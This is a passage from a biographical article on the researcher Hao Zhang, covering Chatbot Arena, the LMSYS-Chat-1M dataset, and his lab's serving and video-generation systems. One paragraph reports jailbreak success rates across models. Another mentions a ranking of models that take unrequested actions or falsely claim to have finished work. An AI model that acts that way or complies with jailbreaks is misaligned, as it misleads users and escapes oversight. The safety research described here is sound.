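The leaderboard became important enough that companies had a reason to game it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025 and objected that a few large companies could test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with freely downloadable parameters shared 30 percent, and training on such data helps a model on Arena-style questions. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.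 In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under rules public since March 2024, and that it showed the best models more often for the users' benefit. It estimated that 50 tests would raise a score by about 11 points, and that the gain would fade as new votes came in. By the formula above, 11 points raise a model's chance of winning an even match from 50 to 51.6 percent, so on LMArena's estimate the selection distorts scores little. That estimate does not address the unequal access to data, and the software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies ignored the scores that companies never had to publish. LMArena promised to mark retired models and to label some heavily pre-tested scores as provisional. Zhang appears to have had no role in running the Arena by then, since it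 had separated from LMSYS in September 2024, but the earliest votes in the study date from when his homepage still listed the Arena among the projects he helped maintain.

### A million conversations

The Vicuna demo and the Arena also produced a record of what people ask chatbots, a kind of data that companies rarely release. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations that users at about 210,000 IP addresses had with 25 models from April to August 2023. Gonzalez, Stoica and Zhang are listed last, in alphabetical order, in the place for senior researchers. The Vicuna announcement six months earlier had listed Zhang with the students.

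Almost half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model. They cover more than 150 languages, and in a sample of English prompts the most common subject was programming. Users had agreed to publication in the terms of use, and the team tried to remove conversations with personal information. It kept unsafe conversations so that others could study them. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 54,427 conversations, or 5 percent, as harmful. Sexual content was the largest category, with 33,968, followed by harassment with 21,167 and violence with 9,499. The true number of harmful conversations is probably higher, because the team found many harmful messages that the filter had missed.

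This was the starting point for the first of two safety experiments. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on about a thousand flagged messages from each of five categories, a thousand harmless ones, and GPT-4's explanations of each label. They then tested it on 110 difficult messages, using a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. The fine-tuned model scored 0.65, compared with 0.35 before the training and 0.71 for GPT-4. OpenAI's newest filter scored only 0.36, but the test put it at a disadvantage because the researchers had picked messages that its previous version failed to flag. Meta's Llama-2 chatbot scored zero because it refused nearly all the moderation tasks.

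For the other experiment they collected 50 jailbreaks, prompts users had written to get a model past its safety training, and gave them to several models. Llama-2 produced flagged text for 16 percent of the prompts, Claude-2 for 18, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 34 each, Vicuna for 66 and Alpaca for 74. The order is believable, since Vicuna and Alpaca had no safety training. The exact rates are less reliable, because there were only 50 prompts and successes were counted with OpenAI's filter, which missed some harmful text.

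Researchers still use the collection. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) draws on its 777,453 English conversations, but warns that many users came to probe and compare the models, which brings in more hostile and explicit prompts. The 5 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to everyday chatbot use.

### LMNet.ai and Snowflake

In 2023 Zhang co-founded LMNet.ai, which was not a spin-off of the Arena. The company joined Snowflake that November. On his UC San Diego homepage, Zhang describes this as joining forces rather than as an acquisition.

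He has worked at Snowflake ever since. Snowflake lists him as a senior software engineer in its AI research group, but he also has a full-time academic career, so the post is presumably part-time. Articles under his name on the company's blog include two from September 2024 about getting more use out of GPUs that serve language models. The latest is from March 2026.

### Arena and RadixArk

Chatbot Arena moved to its own website in September 2024, the same month LMSYS became a legal entity. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) called this a graduation and described LMSYS as an incubator for new projects. In April 2025 the Arena's leaders formed a company, Arena Intelligence, as SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported. In their LMArena announcement, the leaders said that some of them had just finished their doctorates and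 wanted to continue the work, and admitted that they had not fully worked out how to make money.

The company has three founders, and Zhang is not one of them. 新智元's *年入1亿美元！两个90后伯克利室友，搞出最赚钱的AI生意* (2026), a Chinese profile, lists them as Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive; Chiang, the chief technology officer; and Stoica, who had advised the project. Chiang had studied distributed systems under Stoica, and dropped his other research to work on language models when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He and Angelopoulos worked such long hours on the Arena that they ended up sharing a home.

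Arena started earning revenue in September 2025, when it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, triple its valuation eight months earlier, Reuters reported. By June its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October it raised another $200 million in a round led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, which valued it at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

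Arena released a new kind of ranking with that funding round. It measures whether models take actions that users did not ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work they have not done, as described in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena presents itself as a neutral third party, but some of its income now comes from the companies it ranks. This was not the case when it was a university project, and it makes the old questions about equal treatment harder to dismiss.

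RadixArk grew out of SGLang, a program for serving language models that began at LMSYS in 2023 and competes with vLLM. SGLang keeps the KV cache of text it has already processed, so that requests that begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, can share it. In a May 2026 release on Business Wire, RadixArk announced $100 million in funding from investors including Accel, Spark Capital and NVIDIA's venture fund. The release lists Ying Sheng and Banghua Zhu as founders; Zhu is a co-author of the Chatbot Arena paper. The round valued RadixArk at $400 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026). The company sells tools built on SGLang and on Miles, its own open-source program for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

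Sheng was visiting Stoica's lab from Stanford when SGLang started. According to *Ying Sheng*, a promotional profile by YesPress, she joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024, helped lead the team that served its Grok models, and left in August 2025 to start RadixArk. Zheng, the other contact on the Vicuna announcement, took a job at Meta, as the speaker list for SGLang's 2026 summit shows. Zhang stayed in academia, and his own lab produced his later work on evaluation, including the video-game test lmgame-Bench.

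## The faculty post at UC San Diego and the Hao AI Lab, 2023 to 2026

Zhang joined UC San Diego in July 2023 as an assistant professor in the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute, with an affiliate post in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering. His group, the Hao AI Lab, works mostly on making trained models run faster and at lower cost. Its best-known systems are DistServe, which serves language models, and FastVideo, which generates video.

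In early 2026 the lab had 17 members besides Zhang: eight doctoral students, one visiting doctoral student, four master's students and four undergraduate interns. Three of the doctoral students, Junda Chen, Lanxiang Hu and Mingjia Huo, have Tajana Rosing, a computer science professor at the university, as a second adviser. Chen worked on DistServe, and Peiyuan Zhang, another doctoral student, is first author of one of the lab's main papers on video. The lab lists as sponsors the data science institute, NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Snowflake (where Zhang also works), and the smaller companies Lemonslice, Modal and GMI.

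### DistServe

The vLLM team had measured success by how many requests a GPU could handle at a given average speed. In *DistServe*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted only the requests that ran fast enough for the user, and found that the usual way of serving models wasted much of the hardware.

A language model answers a request in two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one by one. Users notice prefill as the wait before the answer starts, and decoding as the speed at which the rest appears. A chatbot should start answering quickly, but after that it only has to produce text faster than the user reads.

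Prefill and decoding also use a GPU differently. Prefill can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, so it is limited by how fast the GPU can calculate. With a 13-billion-parameter model, a single 512-token prompt keeps an A100 almost fully busy. A decoding step handles only one new token per request, so it is limited by how fast the GPU can read from memory and needs a large batch to be efficient.

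Servers at the time ran both phases on the same GPU, often in the same batch. A batch takes as long as its slowest part, so users whose answers were already being generated had to wait while the GPU processed a new user's prompt. A single long prompt can slow token generation for other users by a factor of 2 to 30, according to Hao AI Lab (2025). The new user also waits longer, because the other requests use part of the GPU. Running the phases in turn does not solve the problem, because requests in one phase then have to wait for the other.

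DistServe puts the two phases on different GPUs to raise serving goodput, the highest rate of requests at which a set share, usually 90 percent, meet the limits on both waiting times. (Pollux used the same word for the useful progress of a training job.) In an example from the Hao AI Lab, a server completes ten requests per second but only three within the limits, so its goodput is three requests per second.

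The case for separation rests on a small experiment with a 13-billion-parameter model on A100s, with prompts of 512 tokens and answers of 64. The limits were 0.4 seconds for the first token and 0.04 seconds for each later one. A GPU doing both jobs could meet the first limit at about 3 requests per second and the second at 1.6, so its goodput was 1.6. A GPU that did only prefill managed 5.6, and one that did only decoding managed 10. The gain then depends on how many GPUs each phase gets:

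| Arrangement | Prefill capacity (requests per second) | Decoding capacity (requests per second) | Goodput per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU for both phases | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One for prefill, one for decoding | 5.6 | 10 | 5.6 / 2 = 2.8 |
| Two for prefill, one for decoding | 11.2 | 10 | 10 / 3 = 3.3 |

With one GPU for each phase, the decoding GPU is idle almost half the time. A second prefill GPU nearly balances the phases, and each GPU then handles 2.1 times as many requests as before.

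Separating prefill from decoding means the KV cache has to travel from one GPU to another. For a 512-token prompt on the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, the cache is 1.13 GB. Ten such requests per second require a 90-gigabit-per-second connection, but the connections between servers in the team's cluster ran at only 25. DistServe therefore cuts the model into stages, as Alpa did, and places the prefill and decoding copies of each stage in the same server. Each layer's cache goes only to the same layer in the decoding copy, so it never has to cross the slow network between servers. Even for the 175-billion-parameter model, the transfers took less than 0.1 percent of the total time.

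Once the phases are apart, each can also have its own way of splitting the model. For prefill, Zhong and colleagues treat the GPU as a queue. If each prompt takes D seconds to process and R prompts arrive per second at random, then

average time to first token = D + RD² / (2(1 − RD))

where the first term is the computing and the second is the waiting. With two GPUs, splitting every operation between them shortens D, though not by half, because the GPUs have to communicate. Cutting the model into two stages leaves D as it was, but the first GPU can accept the next prompt after half the time, which shortens the queue. Suppose that D is half a second and that splitting the operations makes it 1.6 times faster. At one request per second, split operations give an average of 0.38 seconds and stages 0.54. At three requests per second, the averages are 2.7 and 0.88 seconds, and the stages are much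 the better choice.

Because real prompts vary in length, DistServe simulates each possible arrangement instead of relying on this formula. It runs the simulations on requests modelled on recent traffic and picks the arrangement with the highest goodput per GPU. The simulated share of requests that met the limits was within two percentage points of the measured share. For the largest model, the search assigned nine GPUs to prefill and twelve to decoding, a plan an engineer would have been unlikely to find by hand.

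### How much DistServe gained

The main tests used 32 A100s and OPT models of three sizes. The opponents were vLLM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-MII. The figures show how many times more requests DistServe handled per GPU with 90 percent of them within the limits:

| Task | Compared with vLLM | Compared with DeepSpeed-MII |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.0 to 4.6 | 1.6 to 7.4 |
| Code completion | 5.7 | 1.6 |
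| Summaries of long texts | 4.3 | 1.8 |

The 7.4 in the paper's abstract is thus the best result against one competing system on one task. The abstract's other main figure, that DistServe could meet time limits 12.6 times tighter, comes from the comparison with vLLM on summaries. The team had to choose its own time limits because nobody had published any for these tasks, and it generated the arrival times at random. Different limits would have given different ratios. The gain does seem to come from the separation, because vLLM's goodput did not improve when the researchers simulated every way of splitting the model that it supported.

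DeepSpeed-MII did better than vLLM on code and summaries because it already had its own remedy, chunked prefill. It cuts a long prompt into pieces and processes each piece together with a few decoding requests, so no answer stalls for long. But the prompt itself takes longer to process. If 512 tokens are enough to fill the GPU, pieces of 256 roughly double the wait for the first token on longer prompts. Processing each piece also requires rereading the cache of all the earlier ones. Eight pieces need 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 reads, compared with about eight for a prompt processed whole.

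Zhong and colleagues accept that chunked prefill may be better for overnight jobs, where only total output matters, and that separating the phases has little benefit for someone with only one or a few GPUs. They also warn that separation creates a new risk, because the failure of one decoding GPU can stop all the prefill GPUs that depend on it. Du, Hongbin Zhang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University (2026) argue that full separation needs faster network connections than ordinary clusters have, and they propose partial separation for those clusters.

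### From resistance to standard practice

Few people used the idea at first. Zhang's lab met resistance from open-source developers in 2024 because separating the phases meant rebuilding much of a working server. In March 2025 NVIDIA announced Dynamo, its open-source software for serving models across a data centre, with separate prefill and decoding workers. By November 2025 vLLM, SGLang and Ray's serving software also supported the method. Hao AI Lab attributes the change to companies that had begun to compete on response times and to run models on hundreds of GPUs, a scale at which the rebuilding is worth the effort.

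In one large test of this kind, the SGLang team served the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with three servers for prefill and nine for decoding. This is the opposite balance from the experiment with three GPUs, and the difference illustrates why it helps to set the two numbers independently.

Credit for this work is spread more widely than the lab's retrospective suggests when it calls the DistServe team "the original designers of disaggregated serving". The DistServe paper names three projects that had the same idea at about the same time, Splitwise, TetriInfer and DéjàVu. Five of the paper's eight authors were at Peking University, including the first two and the corresponding author, Xin Jin. Chen and Zhang were the two from UC San Diego, with Zhang listed last. Still, NVIDIA names DistServe among the research behind Dynamo, so the lab is not alone in saying that it influenced that product.

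### FastVideo

FastVideo is the lab's open-source software for training and running video generators. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many passes through a neural network, often about 50. In every pass, attention layers compare each piece of the video, called a token, with every other piece. A standard test clip for MiniMax H3, a model that generates video with sound, has 58,758 tokens (vLLM, 2026), which gives a layer about 3.5 billion pairs to compare. FastVideo cuts the number of comparisons, the number of passes, or both.

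Sliding tile attention, from early 2025, compares each piece only with its neighbours in space and time. Earlier methods did this with a window that moved one token at a time. GPUs calculate in blocks, so such a window cuts through many blocks that the GPU must process in full and then partly discard. The lab's version moves the window a whole block at a time. *Fast Video Generation with Sliding Tile Attention* (2025) reports that this reduced the time for a clip from 945 seconds to 501 with HunyuanVideo, a leading open model of the time, without retraining. Further training reduced it to 268 seconds, with a 0.09 percent drop on VBench, a test of video quality.

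Attention limited to a fixed neighbourhood misses connections between distant parts of a video. Video sparse attention, the lab's next method, lets the model learn which parts to compare. It first roughly compares whole blocks, then compares individual tokens only within the blocks that scored highest. On a small version of the open model Wan 2.1, this made attention six times faster but cut the total time only from 31 seconds to 18, because the rest of the network ran no faster.

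Reducing the number of passes gives much larger gains. In distillation, a new model learns to produce in a few passes the kind of result that takes the original dozens. The lab's FastWan models need three passes, and FastVideo's *FastWan2.1 T2V 14B Diffusers* reports speedups of up to 50 times at 480p and 70 times at 720p. Those figures cover only the removal of noise, not the work of turning the result into a finished video.

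In March 2026 the lab released Dreamverse, a program for making 30-second videos at 1080p in real time. The user types an instruction, watches the result and asks for changes, such as another camera angle. The lab published the code in May. Dreamverse uses the open model LTX-2 and needs one B200, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA. Middle East AI News credited a UAE lab in its article *UAE lab breaks the speed barrier in AI video generation*, probably because MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that was also part of LMSYS, has supported FastVideo.

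FastH3, a distilled version of MiniMax H3, followed in August. The lab made it with Nuva Lab and a team at NVIDIA. It takes 4 passes instead of the original's 49, and it skips 90 percent of the comparisons. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *FastH3 Preview v1* (2026), it generated a 15-second clip with sound in 47.2 seconds on one B200, about 14 times faster than the original, and in 15.5 seconds on eight B200s.

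The vLLM developers then served a version without the sparse attention on eight of NVIDIA's newer B300s, and it produced a finished ten-second clip in about 8.7 seconds. About three of those seconds went to decoding the video, moving it off the GPUs and compressing it, so cutting more passes would save less time. They had not yet compared this version's quality with the original's on matched prompts. FastH3 accepts only text, while the original also accepts images, video and sound.

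### lmgame-Bench and other projects

Lanxiang Hu led the work on lmgame-Bench, which tests language models on video games such as Tetris and Super Mario Bros. A player has to see what is on the screen, remember earlier moves and plan ahead, all at the same time. Games also give a score without a human or GPT-4 judge, unlike the tests Zhang had worked on at LMSYS.

Connecting a model directly to a game turned out to be a poor test. Models misread the screen, their results changed with the wording of the prompt, and they might have seen the game's contents in their training data. The lab therefore put software between the model and the game. The software describes the screen in text, keeps a memory of past moves and standardises the prompts. This makes the scores steadier, but they now measure the model and the software together, so a model that reads images poorly can still do well.

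The researchers tested 13 leading models of 2025. The games were hard for all of them but clearly separated the stronger models from the weaker ones. Training a model on a single game with reinforcement learning also improved its play in games it had not trained on and its results on other planning tasks. That finding is likely to stay relevant longer than the ranking, since newer models have replaced the ones tested.

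The lab's other current work includes Dynasor, which ends a model's reasoning early when more is unlikely to help, and Jacobi Forcing and d3LLM, which let a model produce several tokens per step. It also includes DistCA, for training on very long texts, and VideoScience-Bench, which tests whether the science in generated videos is correct.

### Gifts and awards

NVIDIA gave the lab a DGX B200, a server with eight B200 GPUs, in spring 2025. The server is at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, and other researchers at the university can use it too. Dillon (2025) recounts in *UC San Diego Packs a Punch of AI Research Power* that NVIDIA had donated a single GPU to Zhang more than ten years earlier, when he was a graduate student. AMD, NVIDIA's competitor, gave the lab a server in December 2025.

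In July 2025 Zhang received one of Google's first junior faculty awards in machine learning and systems, with a $100,000 gift. Bruch (2025) reports in *HDSI Assistant Professor Hao Zhang Receives Google Junior Faculty Award* that Google chose more than 50 professors from 27 American universities. In February 2026 he won a Sloan Research Fellowship, which is more selective and covers seven fields of science. It went to 126 of more than 1,000 nominees and pays $75,000 over two years.

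MIT Technology Review also put him on its list of innovators under 35 in China. UC San Diego (2026) dates this to 2024, while Zhang's homepage gives 2025.

### Public views

Zhang's public statements are mostly about his own field. He and his lab want people outside the large companies to be able to run and study large models. When the DGX B200 arrived, he told Dillon that companies such as OpenAI and Meta rely on tens of thousands of GPUs of this kind, and that the gift would let the university do world-class research "not just in theory, but in practice". The lab also publishes its code to widen access, but anyone who wants Dreamverse to run in real time still has to own or rent a B200. The FastMetal models, small video generators that run on Apple computers, go further towards the lab's aim. The smallest is meant for Macs with 16 GB of memory.

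Zhang's main argument about evaluation, which is also the one behind DistServe, is that a server's total output is a misleading measure if users have to wait too long. He made this argument to students in a guest lecture, *Disaggregating prefill and decode for goodput-optimized LLM serving*. The lab has also made evaluation part of its stated purpose. An early version of its website promised open-source "models and systems", and a later version added evaluations.

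It is harder to tell what he means by "secure". The lab's website has used the phrase "strong, efficient, and secure" models since at least 2024, and Zhang repeated it when he accepted the Google award, without defining "secure" either time. None of the projects on his current list is mainly about security. The closest feature in the lab's recent software is a Dreamverse filter that checks prompts for sexual content and hate speech. Hao AI Lab's *Open-Sourcing FastVideo Dreamverse* describes the filter as optional. Zhang has made no known public statement on AI risk or regulation.
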